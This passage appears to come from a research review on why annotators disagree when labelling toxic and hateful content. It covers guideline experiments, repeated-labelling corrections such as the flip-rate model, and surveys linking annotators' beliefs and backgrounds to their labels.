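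Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, found a similar rise in agreement on toxicity, using 400 tweets from the same collection. Cohen's kappa was 0.52 between two annotators who had only a one-line question about whether a tweet was "toxic or offensive", and 0.75 between two others who had detailed criteria. Four people are too few to say much about guidelines in general. The pairs also differed in background, since the two with detailed criteria were linguistics students trained for the task, while the other two were a marketing student and a linguistics student.

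Hou also found that agreement between people with and without the criteria was only 0.29 to 0.40, lower than within either pair. The criteria seem to have replaced the annotators' idea of toxicity with a different one. Under Hou's rule, a tweet is toxic only if it is both aggressive and explicitly aimed at other people, so a tweet swearing at the writer's own bad luck is not toxic. This rule is easier to apply consistently than "toxic or offensive", but it does not show that an annotator who objects to public swearing is mistaken.

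Even this rule leaves gaps. It measures aggression in points, with one point for an insult and half a point for an imperative, but the published bands are zero, exactly one, and more than one. The reply "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol" addresses somebody and contains an imperative, so it scores half a point and fits none of the bands. An annotator could also count it as jeering at someone's mistake, which is worth a full point and makes it toxic.

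Some projects require high agreement before annotators start the main work. For *HateDay* (2024), a collection of tweets in several languages, the researchers told 36 annotators to follow an extensive guideline strictly, and had them label batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7. In the main task, all three annotators of a tweet agreed 93.4% of the time. Hate speech is rare in ordinary tweets, so much of that agreement probably concerns harmless ones. The training threshold is also a poor measure of how similar people's views of hate speech are, because the researchers kept training annotators until they met it.

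### When a definition changes labels without improving agreement

An earlier experiment had cast doubt on short definitions. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) collected German tweets about the European refugee crisis. They first labelled the tweets themselves and reached an alpha of only 0.38, although they knew the published definitions. They then recruited 56 internet users to judge 20 tweets, randomly assigning 25 to see Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet and 31 to see no definition.

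Each participant said whether the tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Twitter's rule prohibited, among other things, "directly" attacking people because of their ethnicity or religion. Ross and colleagues give the example of a claim that refugees "will live off our money", a generalisation that may be unfair. Two people could read the rule carefully and still disagree about whether the claim is a direct attack.

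The definition did change how participants answered the question about banning tweets. Those who saw it would have banned 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. This group also rarely gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions (18 of 500 cases). Ross and colleagues conclude that participants partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. But participants may instead have taken the ban question to be about Twitter's policy, which was on the screen, in which case their answers didn't measure their own opinions.

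The length of instructions may matter less than what they specify. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with news articles instead of toxic comments. The 354 participants each received one of three definitions for each kind of bias, in a short or a long version. For linguistic bias, average ratings on a six-point scale were 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 for grammar that hides who did something, and 2.97 for demeaning labels. The longer versions explained the same idea with more examples, but agreement was only slightly higher, with an alpha of 0.40 against 0.35 for the short ones.

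This is compatible with the large effect of Röttger's detailed guideline. A fuller definition can leave the hard cases as open as before, whereas a moderation guideline can list those cases and specify how to handle them. Wessel's participants also rated the statement "In my opinion, this article contains [category] bias". Someone who understood the definition perfectly could still take that wording to mean that they should use their own threshold.

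Labels can shift even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five screen layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets. Annotators who saw the options for hate speech and offensive language together on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who labelled all their tweets for hate speech first, then returned to label them for offensive language, marked 33.5%. A team that rewrites its guideline and redesigns its form at the same time can't tell which change affected the labels.

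### Reporting a feature and judging a violation

In all these experiments, annotators judged whether a text fell under a label. Researchers can instead split a moderation rule into simpler questions, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and have a computer apply the rule to the answers. This looks like a good solution if annotators disagree about a rule only because it is complicated.

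Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether asking people about the factual features of an item gives the same result as asking them directly whether it breaks a rule. They wrote rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a discussion forum. The forum rule prohibited threats, obscene language, and negative comments about race, gender, religion or other sensitive characteristics.

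For each of 2,000 comments, 20 annotators said whether each of the three features was present. They didn't know about the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if an annotator said yes to any feature. Another 20 annotators read the rule, said whether the comment broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the feature questions "descriptive", but they asked about specific features and not, as in Röttger's descriptive annotation, about whether annotators personally found a comment hateful.)

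In all four settings, annotators found fewer violations when they judged directly whether the rule was broken, although the two procedures should logically give the same labels. For comments, the share of annotators finding a violation differed between the procedures by about 10 percentage points on average, counting differences in either direction. The net fall was under 8 points for comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

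The evidence about individual comments is weaker than the evidence about the average. The labels differed significantly on 3.5% of comments, but a test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% even when the instructions make no difference. The figure rose to about 10% when the researchers told the feature group that they were assessing whether comments were "respectful". The extra context therefore did not close the gap, and it widened the gap for comments. The researchers also recruited the groups in successive batches, so differences between the people could explain some of the effect. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the effect had the same direction in four settings.

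Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation may harm somebody, while a wrong description is only a factual error. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, an annotator's threshold depends partly on what they think will happen to the comment. One annotator may treat "toxic" as a description, while another thinks the label will get the comment deleted. They could then label it differently even if they agree on how rude it is and whether it should be deleted. Telling them what the labels are for might end the disagreement.

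### Following a rule is not agreeing with it

The high agreement in Röttger's detailed-guideline group shows that crowd workers can apply somebody else's standard fairly consistently. They may still have thought the standard was wrong, since nobody asked them whether they agreed with it. Röttger and colleagues distinguish the belief written into a guideline from the annotators' own beliefs.

The remaining 6.3% disagreement may not be about values either, since even a detailed guideline has gaps. Röttger and colleagues also note that annotators' biases can persist despite explicit guidance. For example, prompts about a writer's dialect reduced racial bias in labels but did not eliminate it.

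Researchers can get direct evidence only by asking the same people about both the rule and their own view. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) did this in *Who Should Set the Standards?* with 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten annotators, from a pool of 106 people from Arab countries, judged each post. They had to check it against a translated list of Facebook's community standards, regardless of their own opinion, and then say whether they personally thought it should be removed. They did not know that the posts came from Facebook or had been deleted.

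Annotators found a violation in 40.6% of judgments but favoured removal in only 28.8%. So in at least 11.8% of judgments, or more than 500 of 4,480, an annotator said that a post broke the rules but should stay up. The true number may be higher, because any judgments in favour of removing a post that broke no rule would shrink the difference between the two percentages. These annotators could evidently, at least sometimes, apply a standard they disagreed with.

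Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 when annotators applied Facebook's standards and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinions, but much of that difference comes from how often they said yes to each question. If both kappas refer to the yes-or-no answers, pairs of annotators agreed about 77% of the time on the standards and 74% on their opinions. Facebook's standards therefore reduced disagreement far less than Röttger's guideline did, although the posts, annotators and rules were all different.

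Answers to the personal question also don't reflect only annotators' values about what counts as a violation, because they can depend on the penalty. An annotator might accept the definition of hate speech and agree that a post meets it, but think deletion is too harsh. In Ross's group without a definition, participants called 40.3% of tweets hate speech and wanted to ban 17.6%.

Another experiment separated annotators' final decisions from the labels the researchers used. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities and 60 people from two demographic groups, and gave them either written rules or similar past cases to guide them. The Reddit members decided whether to keep or remove comments, while the demographic groups rated toxicity. Participants given past cases marked which were good precedents for the new comment, then gave their own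 decision.

In four of the five groups, labels made using precedents matched the group's recorded judgments better than labels made using written rules, by 16 to 23 percentage points. But the improvement was significant only when the researchers derived the label from the precedents people had selected, not when they used people's final decisions. Derived labels can thus follow a group's standard more closely than the annotators' own conclusions do, which makes them a poor guide to what the annotators believe.

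### An experiment that asks both questions

Magdy's study has both questions but only one set of standards. Ross's has two sets of instructions, but its question about banning was too close to Twitter's rule. A better experiment would combine them, as follows:

1. Choose comments near the line between toxic and not toxic, and give every annotator a short guideline.
2. For each comment, ask whether the guideline counts it as toxic. On a separate screen, ask whether a guideline against toxic comments *ought* to count it, leaving aside what should happen to the writer or the comment.
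3. Give a random half of the annotators a detailed guideline. Ask the other half to reread the short one.
4. Ask both questions again about the same comments, keeping the screens identical.

Annotators should know that the researchers will check their answers about what the guideline says, and that their answers about what it ought to say will not affect their pay. Some people will correct slips or change their minds on a second look whatever the instructions, so one group rereads the short guideline to measure how often this happens.

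Suppose 100 pairs of annotators disagree at first about what the short guideline means, and 80 of them agree after reading the detailed one. In the usual experiment, researchers would stop there and report that clearer instructions had removed 80% of the disagreement. With the extra question, they might find that 50 of those 80 pairs had agreed all along about what ought to count and had only read the short guideline differently or made a slip. The other 30 might still disagree about what ought to count, in which case at least one person in each pair is now applying a rule they would have written differently.

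The numbers are invented, and real answers would be messier. Some pairs might disagree about what ought to count before they read the detailed guideline and agree afterwards, perhaps because its examples persuaded one of them or because that person just repeated the rule. The 20 pairs who still disagree about the guideline would also need more investigation, since the comment may be ambiguous or the detailed guideline may have its own gap.

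The researchers would also have to check that annotators can answer the two questions separately. They could include a rule that many people would reject, such as one saying that insults against politicians never count as toxic. If annotators apply the rule but also say it should be different, their opinions are probably their own. If their opinions match the rule almost perfectly, the experiment has the same problem as Ross's.

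Language models that label comments can be checked in the same way. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models separate criteria for offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. The models often gave a text the same label under two criteria when the correct labels differed, especially when the two criteria were intent and instructions. The correct labels came from another model's scores, and humans checked a sample. A model that makes this mistake can look accurate on texts where the criteria give the same label, so only texts where they give different labels can show whether it is applying the criterion it was given.

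Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, so annotators' explanations of their labels may be unreliable. The two questions partly avoid this problem because they ask annotators to judge a comment, not to explain a label. The guideline can still influence annotators' opinions, so another random group should say what ought to count as toxic before seeing any guideline.

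## Asking the same annotator twice

Researchers can also show an annotator the same comment again some weeks later, without changing the instructions. If Ana first labels "You are an adult. lol" toxic and later labels it harmless, the two labels can't both come from a settled view of such comments. If Ana labels it toxic every time and Ben labels it harmless every time, occasional careless clicks can't explain their disagreement. But even a lasting disagreement may not be about values, because people can misread a rule the same way every time.

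Asking the same annotator twice is most useful where people can reasonably differ. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives the example of favourite ice cream flavours, where people may differ from one another but each person should give the same answer both times. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, in *ARTICLE*, also use self-consistency to distinguish poor work from sincere differences of opinion.

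### Correcting a split for unstable labels

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a correction for whole datasets. They define an annotator's *primary label* as the one the annotator would give most often if they labelled the same comment attentively many times, with no memory of earlier answers. A single label may differ from the primary label because of a slip or a brief change of mind. The probability of this is the flip rate, $p_{\text{flip}}$, or $p$.

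Nobody labels a comment a hundred times, but pairs of repeated labels are enough to estimate $p$. With two options, an annotator can give the same answer twice in two ways. Both answers are the primary label, with probability $(1-p)^2$, or both are flips, with probability $p^2$. The self-disagreement rate $r$ is the probability of anything else:

$$r = 1 - \left[(1-p)^2 + p^2\right] = 2p - 2p^2$$

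Solving for $p$, and taking the solution below one half because the primary label is the more common one, gives

$$p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

In the Jigsaw data, annotators who saw the same comment again contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time when 55% to 60% of all its annotators had called it toxic. Under the formula, this corresponds to a flip rate of about 17.6%, which is lower because either label could have been the flip.

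The last step corrects the split between annotators. Let $q$ be the share of labels that say "toxic" and $q^*$ the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic". The "toxic" labels come from annotators in the second group who didn't flip and from everyone else who did:

$$q = q^*(1-p) + (1-q^*)\,p \qquad\text{so}\qquad q^* = \frac{q - p}{1 - 2p}$$

Suppose 40% of annotators call a comment toxic and the flip rate is 0.122, the average for the Jigsaw data. The corrected share is (0.40 − 0.122) / (1 − 0.244), or about 37%, so most of the split remains. The correction has more effect on lopsided splits. A 20% minority shrinks to about 10%, and a 10% minority would become negative, so Gordon and colleagues set it to zero.

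### Estimating the flip rate from few repeats

Ideally every annotator would label every comment several times, but no project can afford that. The Jigsaw data contain 100,696 repeated labels among 1.8 million comments, and very few comments have more than two. Gordon and colleagues therefore grouped comments into 20 bands by the share of annotators who called them toxic, and calculated one flip rate per band. They assume that annotators change their labels about equally often on comments that are equally divisive.

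For datasets with no repeats, Gordon and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a technique from recommender systems that predicts each annotator's label from the labels of people with similar patterns. They count the share of wrong predictions as the flip rate. On the Jigsaw data this gave 0.163, compared with 0.122 from actual repeats. They acknowledge that the technique predicts outliers badly. This matters to anyone interested in values, because if Ana holds a firm view that no group of annotators shares, the method will tend to treat her labels as flips.

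They tested the correction on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same Jigsaw comment at least three times, treating the annotator's most common answer as the primary label. Correcting a single randomly chosen label per annotator brought accuracy 27% closer to the score based on these primary labels, and ROC AUC 36% closer. The correction therefore reduced the error in both measures but left most of it in place.

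### What happens to classifier scores

ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best published model for the Jigsaw task had scored 0.95 against merged labels. Gordon and colleagues imagined a classifier that always gives the majority's answer, which would score perfectly against merged labels on every task, and asked what it would score against each annotator's own label.

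| Task | Measure | Against labels as recorded | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The often-quoted fall from 0.95 to 0.73 thus compares a real model with a hypothetical one. But the score of a real toxicity model that Gordon and colleagues trained fell by about as much, from 0.973 to 0.726. Most of the fall comes from counting each annotator separately. Removing the estimated flips raises the toxicity score only from 0.697 to 0.734, about an eighth of the distance to 1.

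Gordon and colleagues call the corrected scores the highest that any classifier could get, which is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC. No single answer can match more annotators than the most common one, so accuracy can go no higher. ROC AUC measures ranking, and the imaginary classifier gives the same "not toxic" label to a comment that 40% of annotators find toxic and to one that nobody does. A classifier that scored the first comment higher would get a higher ROC AUC, so 0.73 is not a strict ceiling. A platform that must either remove a comment or leave it up will still go against many annotators' primary labels, however well it ranks comments.

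The correction also gives every annotator an equal vote. Some of the same researchers later developed a method called jury learning, which leaves that choice to its users.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

Researchers can also compare how often two annotators contradict each other with how often each contradicts themselves. If the annotators have the same primary label and the same flip rate, these rates will be equal. Only disagreement beyond that rate suggests a lasting difference between them.

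| Source | Labels | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Estimated disagreement between primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Offensive or not | 74.4% | 68.3% | 12% |
| Kralj Novak and colleagues | Four levels, from acceptable to violent | 88% | 79% | 11% |
| *ToxiFrench* | Toxicity | 97–98% | 90% | 8% |

The estimates in the last column come from applying Gordon's model to the published percentages. Suppose a share $s$ of pairs have different primary labels, and the probability that exactly one person in a pair flips is $r$. Pairs with different primary labels disagree unless exactly one person flips, and the other pairs disagree only if exactly one person flips. With two labels, total disagreement is therefore $D = s(1-r) + (1-s)r$, which gives $s = (D-r)/(1-2r)$. The estimates are rough because they assume everyone has the same flip rate on every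 comment.

The first row comes from *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), which had 16 crowd workers label 50 posts twice, two weeks apart. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all the posts. Even so, if the model is right, well over half of the new disagreement would disappear if everyone gave their primary label. The low self-agreement isn't peculiar to this group, because an earlier hate speech study on the same recruitment platform found self-agreement of 74.5%.

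Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*, studied Slovenian tweets labelled by annotators who worked from written guidelines and met regularly online. Alpha was 0.79 within annotators and 0.60 between them. The French figures, from *ToxiFrench* (2025), are the most consistent, but only one person relabelled the 500 comments, after marking nearly 10% of cases "maybe". Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, relabelled 100 posts themselves at least a week later. Two of them gave each post a single label and matched their earlier answers 91% of the time on average. The other three gave separate labels for different contexts and averaged 86% to 89%.

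People who help design a task, or receive continuous support with it, seem to contradict themselves less than crowd workers. They may understand the rule better or pay more attention. The studies also used different posts and intervals, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

Abercrombie and colleagues also had the same crowd workers judge whether one sentence follows from another. On this task, workers agreed with themselves more than with others by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 on offensive language. If lasting disagreement mainly reflected values, the gap should be larger for offensive language. Three answer options gave people more ways to disagree about the sentences, but it is hard to see what values most of them would involve. People presumably have settled habits of reading, such as how much they let a sentence imply, and they could bring similar habits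 to toxic comments.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify subjective items as those on which annotators agreed with themselves but not with each other. Items on which they agreed little with either themselves or each other would be ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled. To test this, two researchers sorted items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their categories did not significantly predict either kind of agreement. But the two researchers barely agreed on the sorting, with a kappa of 0.26 for the offensive language items, so the test had little chance of succeeding.

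### Stable mistakes and unstable values

Ben will apply his mistaken rule about swear words just as reliably the second time. If 40% of annotators share the mistake and nobody makes slips, the flip rate is zero and the corrected split is still 40 to 60. The same happens when annotators fill a gap in the guideline differently and stick to their readings. Gordon and colleagues list misunderstandings among the things that contaminate labels, but their method can remove only those that make an annotator's answer change from one time to the next.

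They also argue that much of the disagreement in such tasks is probably irreducible because society contests what counts as harassment. That may well be true of society, but repeated labels can't show that it is why annotators disagree. In Röttger's experiment, a detailed guideline removed about three quarters of the disagreement that remained under a short definition. If the annotators with the short definition had labelled the same posts again, many of them might have repeated their answers. The correction would then have kept disagreements that a fuller guideline could resolve.

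Stable mistakes can also come from how a person reads. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive. One regularly fails to notice it and labels "Whatever you say, boss" harmless every time, so their labels consistently differ even though they have the same values.

Kralj Novak and colleagues made almost the opposite inference to Gordon's. They tracked agreement between pairs of annotators during annotation, and took systematic disagreement with everyone else as a sign that an annotator had misunderstood the task, ignored the guidelines or paid too little attention. Like the test questions on the Wikipedia project, this check can also flag a careful annotator with an unusual view.

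Asking for reasons helps to separate these cases. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label whether one sentence follows from another and explain each label in writing. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. If an annotator rejects their own earlier reasoning, the label was probably an error. Ben would presumably still accept his explanation, "no swear words, so not toxic", but a researcher who read it would see that he had misunderstood the rule, which a second label alone would not reveal.

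Chew and colleagues found in these judgments that some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasoning more readily than others did, even after allowing for how strict each person was. They take this as evidence that several coherent readings coexist. They also warn that two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, so a stable pattern does not prove that both sides are right.

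Unstable labels can also express values. Suppose Ana cares about both protecting newcomers and letting people speak bluntly, and which concern prevails depends on what she notices first. She labels a comment "toxic" six times in ten, so the method takes "toxic" as her primary label and treats the other four answers as flips. If every annotator is torn in the same way, 60% of labels are "toxic", the flip rate is 0.40, and the corrected share is (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.80), or 100%. The method would then treat the annotators' conflicting values as error and produce a unanimous "toxic" verdict.

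Gordon and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that a fact checker who changes an answer may have focused on a different part of the article, and might accept either decision. Letting annotators give a range instead of a single answer is one way to record such doubts.

### Random errors and forgotten answers

The formula for $p$ also assumes that flips are independent, meaning that an annotator who makes an error the first time is no more likely to make one the second time. But some comments are easy to misread the same way twice. An annotator who misreads "adult" as "idiot" once could easily do it again, and the method would count the repeated error as a stable opinion.

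Flip rates also vary between people. If half the annotators click at random and the other half always label a comment "not toxic", a quarter of all labels will be "toxic". The random half contradict themselves 50% of the time and the others never do, so the average self-disagreement rate is 25% and the formula gives a flip rate of about 0.146. The corrected share is then about 15%, even though nobody thinks the comment is toxic. Calculating a separate flip rate for each annotator would solve the problem but would require many more repeats.

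There is some direct evidence that labelling errors follow patterns. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, errors clustered strongly by text and less strongly by annotator and labelling round. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) compared one expert's labels for the parts of three Sumerian myths with labels the same expert gave months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but named the parts differently. The changes were not random, since both rounds followed much the same sequence of labels, one step apart. A study of one expert labelling ancient myths is weak evidence about crowd workers labelling insults, but it shows how a single shift in how a person applies a scheme can make them contradict many of their earlier labels.

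An annotator who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it without judging the comment again, which makes labels look more stable than they are. Crowdsourcing projects often repeat questions as attention checks, so the second showing may come soon after the first. Among more than 80,000 papers on language processing, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported self-agreement. Where they could tell the interval, people had usually given both answers in a single session. Two of the papers varied the interval, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people contradicted themselves more as the interval grew.

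Memory distorts the corrected share more when the split is more lopsided. Suppose annotators would contradict themselves 30% of the time if they had forgotten their first answers, but memory halves this to 15%. For a comment that 40% call toxic, the corrected share comes out as 38% when it should be 34%, a small error. For one that 20% call toxic, it comes out as 14% when it should be about 3%, so researchers would report a lasting minority view that almost no annotators hold.

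Waiting longer reduces the problem but gives people time to change their minds. If Ana reads about newcomers leaving forums and becomes stricter, her two labels will differ even though she meant both. To distinguish this from a slip, researchers could show her both labels and ask whether she gave the first by mistake or has since changed her mind.

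## Surveys that link labels to annotators' beliefs and backgrounds

Repeated labels can show that one annotator always calls a comment toxic and another never does, but they don't explain why. To look for an explanation, researchers survey the annotators about their beliefs, experiences and backgrounds, and check whether the answers predict their labels.

If annotators' survey answers predict their labels, the labels can't all be accidental errors. Conservatives and liberals presumably click the wrong button about equally often, so such errors alone would create no difference between them. However, someone who ticks the right-hand end of every scale without reading will seem to hold strong beliefs and to find everything toxic. Attention checks catch the worst cases, but not people who habitually choose high numbers.

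Discussions of these surveys often conflate three claims: that groups differ in their labels, that beliefs predict labels, and that beliefs cause labels. A survey can establish the first two fairly easily, but the third requires evidence that changing a belief changes the label. Even if beliefs do cause labels, the disagreement is about values only if the beliefs concern what ought to count as toxic, rather than what a word means or how the world works.

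### Groups that differ

The largest of these surveys covered 17,280 crowd workers in the United States. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) gave each worker 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, so that five people rated each of 107,620 comments on a five-point scale. All five chose the same point for only 15% of comments. The other 85% includes minor disagreements, such as when one person called a comment "slightly toxic" and the rest called it "not at all toxic". The researchers had also oversampled the kinds of comment on which pilot annotators disagreed most.

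They then counted ratings of "moderately toxic" and above as toxic, and estimated how each trait changed the odds of a toxic rating with the other traits held constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic comments. If a non-LGBTQ+ annotator calls 30% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ annotator would call about 41% toxic. People who considered religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of those who considered it unimportant, the biggest difference for any trait. People who had witnessed toxic comments online were less likely to label new ones toxic, with 0.78 times the odds of those who had not. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives and liberals.

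Group differences like these can come from knowledge or from values. Kumar and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ participants may notice attacks that other people miss. If so, the others lack knowledge, and might label a coded insult toxic once someone explained it. The researchers also suggest that past targets of harassment sympathise with other targets and take a stricter view of what counts as toxic. In that case, an explanation wouldn't change a more tolerant annotator's label. The survey results fit both accounts.

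Members of a targeted group sometimes rate a comment as less toxic than outsiders do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Members of the latter groups may have recognised reclaimed words and in-jokes that outsiders took for abuse, or they may have understood the content as outsiders did but minded it less.

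Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of English-language comments, and let them answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose that option about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. It seems unlikely that people in Ghana or China understood the comments better than Americans did. They may have been more willing to guess, or less willing to admit confusion. The researchers removed the "do not understand" answers before comparing regions, but they couldn't remove the guesses, so part of what looks like a cultural difference may be a difference in comprehension.

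Half of the participants also saw a definition of "extremely offensive" language. A companion analysis, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), reports that regional differences were somewhat smaller among people who saw the definition, but still significant. The definition described only the top of a five-point scale, so people could still interpret the other four points differently. Comparing the two groups is therefore a weak test of how much of the regional difference came from people reading the question differently.

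### Beliefs that predict ratings

Questions about beliefs measure values more directly than questions about age or nationality. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies with annotators in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearing aimed at no social group. The annotators then answered questions on seven attitudes. The table gives the correlations with offensiveness ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A dash means the researchers found no significant correlation.

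| Annotator's beliefs | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing | Posts in African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 | – |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 | – |

These correlations with ratings of anti-Black posts are large for this kind of research. For ratings of how *racist* the posts were, the correlation with racist beliefs was −0.57, so these beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation in annotators' average ratings. Careless mistakes can't plausibly explain a correlation that strong. Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions and gave no definition, so the annotators weren't misreading a guideline either.

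It is less clear that the correlation reflects values. The racist beliefs scale measures both resentment towards racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists, which is partly a factual belief. One of the posts was "I don't get government benefits just for being white". An annotator who thinks Black people do get benefits for being Black may take this as a fair complaint about policy. Showing that person how benefits work might change their label, although someone who resents a group may not be open to the evidence. The scale combines resentment and denial, so its correlation with ratings can't separate mistaken factual beliefs from different values.

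In the second study, which was closer to an ordinary annotation project, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, so the finding doesn't depend on five hand-picked examples.

Davani's participants filled in a questionnaire on six kinds of moral concern, including purity and care, which covers protecting people from emotional and physical harm. One statement in the questionnaire is that everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard. Participants who scored one point above their country's average for care, on a five-point scale, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The difference for purity was 0.05 points.

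Both effects are small and could partly reflect some participants' habit of choosing high numbers. When Davani and colleagues grouped participants by their moral answers, one of the six groups agreed strongly with statements of every kind. Some of its members may care deeply about everything on the list, while others may tend to agree with whatever they read. Sap's results are harder to explain this way, because annotators with more racist beliefs tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings.

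### How much backgrounds explain

A trait can affect labels reliably and still explain very little of the disagreement. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 annotators in the United States each rate the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100, using their own values and judgment. The requests ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, with borderline cases deliberately overrepresented. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers also accounted for combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

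Li and colleagues point out that annotators' traits couldn't have explained much, because most of the variation was between requests. A trait by itself also only shifts all of a person's ratings up or down together. If Ana is stricter than Ben about privacy but more lenient about drugs, they can disagree often and still have the same average. A model that looks only at how traits affect ratings overall would miss this difference in their values.

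The small percentages may even be too high. Li's model of traits included a separate baseline for each request but not for each annotator, so it treated Ana's 150 ratings almost as if they came from 150 different people. This makes chance differences among 100 people look statistically significant.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, corrected for this when they reanalysed four datasets, including Kumar's and Davani's. They gave each annotator and each comment a separate baseline, and kept only effects that were clearly different from zero. In two of the datasets, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, although an earlier analysis of one of them had found demographic differences. In Davani's data, they split the annotators into random halves, and care was the only trait with a clear effect in both.

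Only two annotator characteristics remained in all three samples from Kumar's data: whether the person was fine with seeing the particular comment and whether they wanted it removed. People who want a comment removed will tend to call it toxic, so this result explains little about why they do.

Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is strict. It pushes small effects towards zero, and they could analyse only about 16% of Kumar's data, so their results don't show that backgrounds are irrelevant. They also found effects that appeared only for certain comments. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. Another effect was an accident of sampling. Comments with many misspellings and slang words went to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A team that looked only at the statistics might have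 taken this for a religious difference.

The share of variance attributed to annotators also depends on which texts researchers choose. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels for sexism to differences between tweets, and 8% to demographics and everything else. If a sample mixes obviously sexist tweets with obviously harmless ones, nearly all the variance will be between tweets. In Davani's data, which overrepresents comments that earlier annotators disagreed about, 39.5% of the variance came from differences between individuals, 2.9% from country and 0.7% from region.

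Davani's participants differed much more as individuals than as members of countries or regions. Their agreement scores were not much higher within regions (0.09 to 0.14) than across them (0.09 to 0.11). A missing group difference therefore does not rule out value disagreement. If 40% of men and 40% of women think condescension should count as toxic, gender does not predict an annotator's view, but two randomly chosen annotators will disagree about it 48% of the time.

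Opposite differences between groups can also cancel out. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) illustrates this with two invented comments, one that men call toxic and women don't, and one that women call toxic and men don't. Pooling the ratings of both comments hides the disagreement, because each group has called one comment toxic. Something similar may have happened to political differences in Kumar's survey, where conservatives and liberals had nearly the same odds of calling a comment toxic overall. In Sap's first study, conservatives were more lenient towards anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing, and these differences could easily cancel out in a mixed sample of comments.

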